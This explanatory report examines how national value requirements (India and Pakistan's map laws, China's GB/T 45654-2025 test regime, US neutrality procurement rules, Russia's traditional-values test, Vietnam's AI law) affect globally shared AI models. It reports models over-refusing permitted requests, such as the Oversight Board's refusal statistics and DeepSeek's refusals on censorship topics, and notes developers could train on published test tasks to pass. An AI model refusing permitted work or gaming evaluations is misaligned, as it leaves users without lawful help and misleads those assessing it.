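# National value requirements on globally deployed AI models

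## Shared models, national rules and what fragmentation means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, serve the same AI models to people in almost every country. A *shared model* is one trained model, or one family of models, with users in many countries. Governments increasingly set *value requirements*, which are rules about what a model may, must or must not say, or what outlook its answers may express. To meet one country's requirements, a company can add a *national layer* to the shared model, such as an instruction or a filter. The behaviour that stays the same everywhere is the *common core*. Problems arise when no single answer can meet the requirements of two countries.

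Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, is a clear case. A student in Delhi and a student in Lahore might each ask the same assistant for a map of the two countries that shows the border. India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* makes it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine or both, though a court can take up the case only if the government complains. Pakistan's *Surveying and Mapping (Amendment) Act, 2020* bans printing, displaying or circulating an "incorrect and unofficial version of map of Pakistan", on paper or in digital form, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of five million rupees, or both.

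The official maps contradict each other. India's shows the whole region as Indian. Pakistan's, which Prime Minister Imran Khan presented in August 2020, includes Indian-controlled Kashmir, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. On the day Khan presented it, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2020) dismissed it as "an exercise in political absurdity". Neither country's act mentions AI. It is not obvious whether a reply to one student counts as publishing under the Indian wording, but the Pakistani wording mentions digital display and looks broad enough to cover it.

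Mapmakers faced this problem before AI developers did. Google (2009) described running its maps on 32 regional domains and showing all points of view as far as local law allowed. In 2020 the Indian broadcaster NDTV, relaying a Washington Post report, said that Kashmir appeared as part of India to people searching from India and as disputed to people searching from Pakistan. Google can do this by switching between stored versions of a border. A language model composes each answer anew, and the same border may appear in a school essay or in a website's code, so storing a second version does not solve the problem.

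### How a chat model comes to behave as it does

The developer (the company that trains the model) begins with *pretraining*, in which software adjusts the model's *weights*, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts well how a passage of text will continue. The text comes largely from the public internet, so what people have written there about Kashmir, and in what proportions, influences the model. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant and largely determines the assistant's manner and what it refuses to do.

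Both stages change the weights, but a *system prompt* does not. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's first message, and the operator can rewrite it in an afternoon. A *guardrail* is a separate model or filter that checks what goes into the main model or comes out of it. When reporters at the German broadcaster DW asked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek about Taiwan, it produced an answer on the island's legal status. Seconds later that text vanished and "Let's talk about something else" appeared in its place. The main model had evidently written the answer, and most likely a separate filter removed it.

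Some parties have more control over a model's behavior than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, sorts instructions into five levels of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules hold in every conversation, and only OpenAI can write at the system level. "Developer" refers to a business customer rather than OpenAI, for example a shop that uses OpenAI's programming interface to build a customer-service assistant on the model. Users can steer whatever the levels above them leave open. Guidelines are defaults, on style for example, that even a hint from the context can override.

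None of these levels belongs to a government. OpenAI writes the root rules, partly to prevent violations of law. A state's requirement affects the model only when OpenAI or its customer adds it to one of these levels, or to the training or guardrails.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), responsibilities are divided as before, with OpenAI setting the boundaries and training models to respect them, business customers directing their applications within those boundaries, and users directing the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. Both versions describe how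 OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully match the document. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not monitoring or the other layers of a product.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that business customers may find it much harder to override limits inside the underlying model than to add their own policies on top.

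### Hosted and downloadable models

The models discussed so far are *hosted*, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a cloud company operates. Users send text to the server and get answers back, but the weights stay on the server, so the developer can change the model for everyone at once. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations that had used them continued automatically with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

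The developer of a *downloadable*, or open-weight, model publishes its weights, and anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to "run and customize models on their own infrastructure". A ministry or local company can train its copy further to suit national rules without the developer's help. The developer cannot repair faults in copies that other people already hold, or make those people keep using its guardrail.

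| What shapes the answers | Who decides, for a hosted model | Who decides, for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer | Developer |
| Post-training | Developer | Developer first, then whoever holds the copy |
| System prompt | Developer and business customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Guardrail | Developer; the customer can add its own | Whoever runs the copy, if they want one |
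| Updates and retirement | Developer | Whoever runs the copy |

### Local facts, local law and local values

People who ask for a "localised" assistant may want different things. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes local relevance as speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values. It helps to consider these separately, because some are much more disputed than others.

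Local facts cause the least trouble. The emergency number is 112 in Germany and 911 in Canada, and an assistant can give the right number for the user's location without making a concession to anyone. A German on holiday in Canada, for example, needs 911.

A local law has a territory, an authority that enforces it and usually a penalty, as the two map acts do. It should affect a model's answers only in that territory, but models do not reliably limit it that way. The Oversight Board used an internet address in Australia to ask ten commercial models for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about permissive countries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, as a reason for refusing to write a flyer against the King of Thailand.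 The Board could not determine the cause of the pattern, and it cautions that the reasons models give for their refusals are unreliable.

Local values are the outlook an answer expresses where no law dictates its content. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of downloadable models built around Arabic, gives unusually frank examples. Under its instructions for producing post-training data, answers on territorial conflicts should avoid political bias, "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" and emphasise sovereignty and strategic stability. Answers on social inequality should mention relevant government programmes and explain the reasons for policy. An answer that did none of this could still be accurate and legal, but it would express a different outlook.

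OpenAI treats law and values differently in its own consumer products. Under its localisation policy, adaptation to a country may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI may omit information to meet legal requirements, but it must then tell the user in the answer what type of information is missing and why. The company encourages business customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

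Kashmir raises questions of fact (which army holds which valley), law (which map a person may publish) and values (whose claim deserves more sympathy). States do not always keep these separate. The Pakistani act uses the word "incorrect" for a forbidden map, which presents a legal requirement as a geographical fact.

### What fragmentation can cost

*Fragmentation* is the splitting of a shared model into national versions that people can no longer test, update or rely on together. A model can vary between countries without being fragmented, for example by giving each country's own emergency number. Whether it is fragmented depends on what users and developers lose, and there are four losses to look for.

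A shared model allows shared safety testing. If every country uses the same model with the same instructions and filters, testers who find a dangerous fault in one country have found it for all of them. Adding a national layer creates a new combination, and test results for the common version may not hold for it. Suppose forty countries each had their own layer and the developer released six updates a year. Testing every combination fully would take 240 rounds a year instead of six. In practice, testers would look for shortcuts, and how far they could trust them depends on how well each layer stays separate from the rest of the system.

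Fragmentation can also mean that countries stop receiving updates at the same time. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's release notes, contains a small example. Some organisations have their answers computed on servers in the United Arab Emirates, but GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026, does not support this arrangement. OpenAI plans to retire the older GPT-5.6 Terra from its Work and Codex products on 23 December 2026, but workspaces with the Emirati arrangement will keep it for now. The arrangement concerns where the computing happens, not what a model may say. A value requirement could delay a country's updates in the same way if the layer that implements it needed new approval for each release. The country would then wait for safety fixes as well as new abilities.

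Shared models already do not always give everyone the same facts. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) tested whether language models name the same owner of a disputed territory in different languages. In one case the answer was Spain when the question was in Spanish or English, and Morocco when it was in Arabic. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but it is not clear that the problem has gone away. According to Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how countries and brands appear in AI answers, sent ChatGPT identical questions about Israel from four countries and found different framing. National layers would add deliberate differences to these accidental ones.

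A shared model can behave the same way for every user and still spread one country's omissions to all of them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured how often models refused to handle text from Wikipedia pages on subjects such as censorship in China and the persecution of Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of the time, at nearly the same rate in English as in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the time.

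Finally, small markets lose affordable access to models. Few countries can build a leading model themselves, as OpenAI points out, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the alternative. Most will have to adapt somebody else's, as Estonia is doing in a pilot of ChatGPT for students that draws on the local curriculum. Much of the cost of a national version does not depend on the country's size. A hypothetical version that cost $2 million a year to build and test would cost $2 per user with a million users, but less than half a cent per user with 500 million. A developer facing many demands for national versions may serve the large markets and leave the small ones with an old version or none.

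These losses come in degrees, and each can occur without the others. Google's maps show different borders in different countries, but Google can still update the roads everywhere on the same day. The Emirati workspaces have yet to receive a newer model, although nobody has changed what the current one may say. A one-line instruction about maps changes the shared model's behavior far less than months of extra training on a downloaded copy, after which nobody can assume that the original safety test results still apply.

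### Standards, conformity assessment and certificates

Other industries have long had national versions of shared products, and they rely on a few key terms. A *technical standard* is a published document, usually written by a committee of experts, that sets out requirements or methods, such as how far apart the pins of a plug must be or how to measure the temperature of a toaster's casing. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law or contract refers to it.

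*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing whether a product meets stated requirements. According to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, these requirements may come from regulations and contracts as well as standards, so the term also covers checks against a state's value requirements. Testing is one part of the process and determines particular characteristics of the product. A *certificate* is an independent body's written assurance that the product meets the requirements, while a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is called a *declaration*. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other bodies.

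Under the international vocabulary standard, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, gives assurance that a product has met the requirements but does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A certificate also covers only what the assessors examined. If a laboratory certifies a model with a given system prompt and guardrail, and a second country then adds its own filter, the certificate does not cover the new combination, and somebody has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

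## What governments require of a model's answers

A laboratory cannot certify that a model meets a country's value requirements until someone puts them in a form that a test can measure. Some governments have gone much further with this than others. A Chinese national standard sets minimum numbers of test questions and percentage pass marks, whereas a Vietnamese law calls for compliance with "Vietnamese cultural values" without defining them.

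### Four types of requirement

A *prohibition* bars certain content. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids using AI to make or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security, social order or safety.

A *mandate* requires a model to say certain things or express a certain outlook. Russia passed an AI law in July 2026 that creates two official classes of model. To qualify for either, a model must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026).

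A *neutrality rule* requires a model not to take sides. Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, requires language models bought by the US government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the White House budget director, Vought, tells agencies how to apply the order.

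A *process rule* governs what the developer does, such as testing, documenting and disclosing, but not the content of the model's answers. For example, the Vietnamese law requires providers of high-risk systems to "compile, update, and store technical documentation and operation logs".

The type of rule affects whether one model can satisfy several countries at once. Developers can usually satisfy different countries' process rules together, because they can file one set of documents in Hanoi and another in Brussels without changing the model's answers. A model could also satisfy every country's prohibitions by leaving out everything that any country bans, but users everywhere would then be subject to all of those restrictions. Mandates may be impossible to satisfy together, because one country can require an answer that another forbids. A neutral answer does not resolve such a conflict.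 For example, a map that marks Kashmir as disputed matches neither India's official map nor Pakistan's.

### China's standard for generative AI

The Chinese standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is usually called GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English. Some of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

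The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. The binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued on 10 July 2023. The measures require providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The standard is aimed at the same services and, according to its introduction, supports "filing and registration management". Providers therefore have a strong reason to meet the standard before they apply for registration.

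The standard names 31 types of risk in five groups and sets minimum numbers of keywords and test questions for them.

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Keywords per type | Test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting separatism, harming the national image, promoting obscenity | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
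| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None set | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information | None set | 20 |

The "core socialist values" are twelve official values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, equality and the rule of law. The standard defines a violation of these values through eight types of banned content, but does not list the values or require a model to recite them. Many governments outside China also restrict some of these types, such as the promotion of terrorism. Other types protect the Chinese state and its political system, and the eighth covers anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. It is much easier to check a model's answers against a list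 of prohibitions than against a phrase about values.

#### Training data and keywords

The requirements start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, which may be a whole website or dataset, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under any of the first four groups in the table, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples again and applies the same limit. A website on which 6% of the content harmed the national image could therefore not be used for training at all.

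The provider must also filter all the data it keeps. To check the filtering, assessors examine at least 4,000 items by hand for each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then examines at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean. The provider may train on foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio.

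Providers can use keywords to filter training data and to check what users type. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, and providers must update it at least once a week. The standard's minimums for each type add up to 2,500, so it does not specify what the other 7,500 keywords should cover.

#### Question banks and pass marks

The provider writes its own test questions and updates them at least once a month. The questions have to cover every language the service supports.

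| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample per test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 types of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark are in the main text of the standard. The other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods.

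The last row of the table limits *over-refusal*, which means refusing requests that the applicable rules allow. Without it, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse anything that touched on politics. Under the main text, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The questions it should not refuse must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Together, these rules work much like a mandate to answer questions about China's political system without harming the national image.

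The standard contains no sample questions, so outsiders cannot easily tell which questions belong in which of the two banks. DeepSeek's model frequently refuses questions on subjects such as censorship in China. The standard may require these refusals, or the model may be refusing more than the standard requires.

Under the pass marks, a model could also fail completely on separatism, one of the state's most sensitive subjects, and still pass both tests. Suppose a provider's question banks are of the minimum size and include the minimum number of questions on separatism. About 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions would concern separatism, and a model that failed only those would score about 97.5%. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would concern separatism, and a model that answered all of them but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96%. The authorities may run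 their own tests before they register a service.

The standard's 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct output before any further processing. This definition may be the hardest part for the developer of a shared model. Read literally, it means that a guardrail that deletes bad answers does not help a model to pass. Together with the rules on training data, it pushes developers to meet the requirements by changing the model's weights, which is the most expensive way to adapt a model to one country. The provider also has to repeat its safety assessment after every important update.

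It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. In its introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET writes that it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures" are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

The American rules reach developers through government purchasing. Vought's memorandum M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate what companies offer to the public. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it.

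Agencies must write two principles into their contracts. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. Judgments that the user has asked for or can readily see are exempt, so a developer that discloses a slant may be able to keep it.

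Every vendor has to supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the wider system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any training done outside the United States. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the regulations of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A developer that had altered its shared model to pass the Chinese tests might have to tell an American agency about the change. The wording also covers American states, so changes made for California would count. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights.

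The Department of Energy turned the principles into a contract clause in May 2026. Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The contractor must test for bias, where feasible with prompt pairs. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare their quality. The clause sets no pass mark, but the contractor must confirm every year that the system still complies. If the contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or seek to terminate the contract.

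A neutrality rule is itself a value requirement, because somebody has to decide which questions have two respectable sides and which have a correct answer. For example, a truthful answer about the age of the Earth disfavours the viewpoint that the planet is a few thousand years old. If a contracting officer applied the department's wording literally, that answer would breach the clause's neutrality principle while satisfying its truth-seeking principle. In practice the officer would surely treat the Earth's age as a matter of fact, but that is a judgment about which viewpoints count. The order itself makes some of these judgments in its title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and in its opening section, which singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a harmful ideology.

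Defenders of neutrality can fairly reply that it is less demanding than a mandate and that prompt pairs make it partly measurable. A prompt pair can show whether a model treats two positions alike, but not whether they deserve equal treatment, because the tester already decided that by choosing the pair.

### Russia's test for traditional values

Russia's AI legislation includes a values clause, and the country is now trying to build a test for it. The clause drew questions while the bill was under discussion but stayed in the final version, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reproduces a list of the values from a March 2026 draft, which includes patriotism, collectivism, mercy, human rights and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". A developer would probably struggle to derive one correct answer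 from such a list when, for example, a user asks whether to refuse military service.

The law's two official classes are "sovereign" models, which consist entirely of Russian components, and "national" models, which may include foreign ones under an open licence. Both need a Russian developer and data centres in Russia. Thotahewage and Tarasenko stress that the law does not ban foreign models such as ChatGPT. However, the government may reserve certain uses for the official classes, probably starting with state information systems, and it can extend the list later. A foreign company cannot obtain official status, so the values requirement does not bind it directly, but it can lose customers because of the requirement.

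The national class allows a Russian layer on someone else's shared model. The law firm Denuo names the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of foreign base models that Russian businesses already use. A model built on either one could pass the Russian values check and still carry the omissions that the Chinese developer trained into the base model.

TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) describes draft rules for the check, which the Ministry of Digital Development published in November 2026. A state research institute, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, would examine any model whose developer seeks official status. The developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would then compare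 the model's answers on test tasks with reference data, partly by using other AI models as evaluators. The ministry wants the rules to take effect on 1 March 2027.

The draft provides for updating the test tasks and publishing them at most once a year. This would give developers a clear target, but they could also train a model on the published tasks without changing its other answers. Yandex, a technology company and likely candidate for the test, has also offered to help design it. CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reports that the company presented the government with a plan for a national dataset to test AI on spiritual and moral values. An industry source cited by Meduza says Yandex's own model qualifies for the national class.

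### Vietnam's cultural values and Europe's process rules

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Most providers of existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, while those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Article 4 lists "complying with ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values" among the principles for all AI activities. Article 3 defines eight terms but does not define cultural values.

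Article 2 of the law covers foreign organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in the country and, if the system requires certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. An implementing decree, in force since May 2026, also applies to foreign entities, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes.

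It is much less clear what the principle requires of an answer. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, in *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law*, reads it as a way to keep AI from spreading "foreign cultural biases". The Shiv's *Vietnam’s Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a more critical commentary, argues that the authorities often use concepts such as cultural values and public order as flexible tools for intervening when they see a threat to social stability or official narratives. The law's testing system does not settle the matter, because assessors check high-risk systems against Article 14, which covers risk management, data quality, documentation and human supervision, among other things, but does not mention culture. A system could therefore pass its conformity assessment without anyone checking whether its answers respect Vietnamese values.

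Apart from that principle, the National Assembly of Vietnam mostly wrote process rules modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which the law "largely mirrors", according to JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* (2026). The EU act also binds foreign companies that offer their models in the Union. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The act does not require a chat model to express any particular outlook on history, religion or the state, though it bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and its preamble refers to "Union values".

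European countries restrict speech mainly through general laws that apply whether or not AI is involved, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. A developer that has met every duty in the AI Act may still have to work out how such a law applies to a particular answer, much as it would with the Indian and Pakistani map acts.

### From a phrase to a test

How precisely a government states its requirements depends partly on the instrument it uses.

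| Instrument | Example | What it says about values | What a developer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Vietnam's AI law | "Vietnamese cultural values", undefined | Nothing specific |
| Technical standard | GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 types of risk | Share of acceptable answers and refusals, with pass marks |
| Licence or official status | Russia's national class | "Traditional" values | Published tasks, if the draft rules take effect |
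| Purchasing condition | M-26-04 and the Energy Department's clause | Truth-seeking and neutrality | Prompt pairs, without a pass mark |
| Informal pressure | A private request from an official | Often nothing in writing | Nothing |

Informal pressure is the hardest of these to study. The instructions behind Jais 2's Arabic models emphasize sovereignty, but they are a developer's document, not a law. An outsider cannot tell from the wording alone whether an official asked for this emphasis, the developer guessed what officials would like, or the developer shared their view.

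Governments can also combine these instruments, stating a principle briefly in a statute and leaving the details to a standard or decree that officials can revise more easily. China has done this, and Russia is trying to. Vietnam may yet define its cultural values the same way.

A question bank is much easier for a developer to work with than a phrase such as "national values". Engineers can run the questions after each change to the model and see whether the score has fallen. They can also check whether a short instruction is enough to pass or whether the model needs further training. If they have only a phrase, they have to guess what an official would object to, and if the penalties are heavy, the safe choice is to make the model refuse more than the law requires.

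China's 90% pass mark can make its requirement look more precise than it is, because a person or software still has to judge whether an answer about a famine, for example, harms the national image. Each provider writes its own criteria for these judgments, so two companies could test the same model and get different scores. To repeat either test, a third party would need that company's questions and criteria.

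## Which country's rules apply, and when two sets conflict

A company that serves one model in both India and Pakistan has to decide which country's requirements apply to each conversation. The choice is simpler for structural engineers in Europe because under the Eurocodes, their shared design standards, it depends on the building's location, which is fixed. A chatbot's user may live in one country, hold an account from another and write in the language of a third.

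Two countries can also matter to the same answer. Suppose a woman in Delhi asks how pensions work in Canada. The answer should describe Canadian law, but any Indian rule on what a model may say also applies, because she reads the answer in India. If the developer confuses the two, the model may describe the wrong country's pensions or follow the wrong country's restrictions.

### Signals of jurisdiction

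Developers have six main signals to go on, and each can mislead them.

| Signal | What it indicates | Who it can mislead about |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | Where the connection reaches the internet | Staff in Nairobi whose employer routes all traffic through London |
| Account country | Where the user lived when signing up | A Brazilian who has since moved to Portugal |
| Place of purchase | The country of the bank card or app store | A student abroad whose parents pay the subscription |
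| Business customer's contract | Where the customer is based and which markets it serves | A passenger in Morocco using an Irish airline's assistant |
| Language | Which language the user prefers to write in | A Spanish speaker in Texas |
| User's own statement | Where the user claims to be | Someone who names another country to avoid a restriction |

The best signal of a user's country depends on what it is used for. A state's speech rules usually apply in its territory, so network location is a reasonable guide to which restrictions to follow, but a poor guide to what the user wants to know. A German on holiday in Thailand who asks about a tax return almost certainly means the German one, so the account country is a better clue, although a migrant's account country may be years out of date.

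Google uses several signals to decide which place names to show on its maps. According to Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.*, the phone app uses the SIM card, the network and the phone's regional settings. On the web, Google uses the region selected in the user's search settings, or the device's location if no region is selected. Web users can therefore choose to see another country's version of the map. This does little harm when only the name of a gulf differs, but a government that jails people for publishing maps it considers wrong may object to users having that choice.

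When a service crosses borders, the model's developer may know only its business customer. The Irish airline knows that its passenger is in Morocco, but the developer sees a request from an Irish company. The developer cannot apply a Moroccan layer unless the airline tells it which country the passenger is in.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user, which ChatGPT sometimes does. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026), a study of how location affects ChatGPT's sources, found that ChatGPT responded to 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a ZIP code or city when the user had not given a location, and to 4% when the user had. Location affected the sources most for questions about public services, where ChatGPT cited the websites of individual state governments. It does not always choose sources from the right place. When a user in Boise, Idaho, asked when to plant tomatoes, it cited a university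 in neighbouring Oregon. That error is probably harmless, but a similar one about tenancy law could cost someone their deposit.

Stating a user's nationality or location can also change a model's answers in ways that have little to do with the rules of the user's country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models respond to questions about international conflicts when users state their nationality. The answers changed considerably but rarely in a consistent direction. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the pairs of answers shifted towards the user's country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a location the developer puts in the system prompt can appear in answers to questions unrelated to place.

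### What models assume when nobody names a country

Users often leave out their country because it seems obvious. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country a model assumes when the prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher prepared matching versions in English and Chinese.

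Seven models answered the prompts, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers: with no added system prompt, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with an instruction to "give only one answer". An annotator labelled each answer without seeing which model had written it. The label was either the country whose rules the answer described, "several countries", "generic", or "refusal or off-topic".

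The headline figures come from the condition that allowed only one answer, in which 74.5% of the answers to English prompts described American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts described the rules of mainland China. The other conditions gave different results (see the pooled shares below). The first two rows are calculated from the separate rates for American and Chinese models.

| System prompt | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules |
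|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Only one answer allowed | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When told to give a single answer, the models described American rules roughly three times as often in response to English prompts. Without that instruction, most of their English answers compared several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, they described China's rules about half the time with or without the instruction. A business customer who tells an assistant to be brief and decisive may therefore be making it guess the country, especially in English.

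The language of the prompt affected which country's rules the models described more than where the developer was based. When asked in English, the Chinese models described American rules more often than Chinese ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave 180 answers to prompts in Chinese, and none of those answers described American rules. A Chinese-speaking nurse in Chicago who asks about unemployment insurance could easily get an answer about China.

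The study has limits. Real users seldom type bare noun phrases, and they can add details in later messages. One person labelled all the answers. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%, which is good but leaves room for error in the exact percentages. Wang and Suresh tested only two languages and could not see any hidden instructions the providers had added. They cannot say whether the pattern comes from the training text, the post-training or the wording of the translations. They also did not measure how often the models' assumptions were wrong, and many people who ask about the minimum wage in English do live in the United States.

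Wang and Suresh advise treating language as only a weak signal of the user's country. When the answer depends heavily on the country, the model should ask where the user is or state at the start which country's rules it is describing. If it has to answer before it knows, it can briefly compare several countries. They acknowledge that constant questions would be tiresome, particularly for newcomers who do not yet know the local terms. Stating the country takes one sentence and lets the user notice if the model has assumed the wrong one, so it seems the better default for routine questions.

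The language of a question can change the political views a model expresses as well as the law it describes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question, even though the prompts didn't state the user's nationality. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both languages, and several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English. If a developer used language to choose the national layer, a Taiwanese user writing in Chinese might get Beijing's requirements.

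### When two countries' requirements conflict

Even a developer that always knew the right country would face conflicts between requirements. A little set notation helps to show which conflicts a national layer can resolve. Take one question and list every possible reply, including a refusal. Let C be the set of replies that the common core allows, and N_j the set that country j allows. Separate national layers can work if, for each country taken alone, at least one reply is in both sets:

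C ∩ N_j ≠ ∅ for every country j

A uniform model gives the same reply everywhere, so it needs one that the core and all n countries allow at once:

C ∩ N_1 ∩ N_2 ∩ … ∩ N_n ≠ ∅

The second condition is harder to meet. If one country allows only reply A and another allows only reply B, separate layers can give each country the reply it allows, but a uniform model can't comply with both.

Refusal makes the harder condition look easier to meet than it is. As long as the core allows refusals, a uniform model can satisfy any number of pure prohibitions by staying silent. A true contradiction arises only when something rules out silence, such as a mandate to say something or a limit on refusals in the core or in a country's rules.

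China's 5% limit on over-refusal applies to the whole sample, so a model can refuse up to 15 of 300 questions and still pass. It could therefore refuse a question about one disputed border. If it refused questions on every topic that is sensitive in some country, it would soon use up its 15 refusals.

If country k insists that its rule applies to answers everywhere, the first condition changes, and a layer for country j needs a reply in C, N_j and N_k together. If every country did the same, each layer would have to satisfy every country's rule, which is again the condition for a uniform model. Separate layers help only as long as states limit their rules to their own territory.

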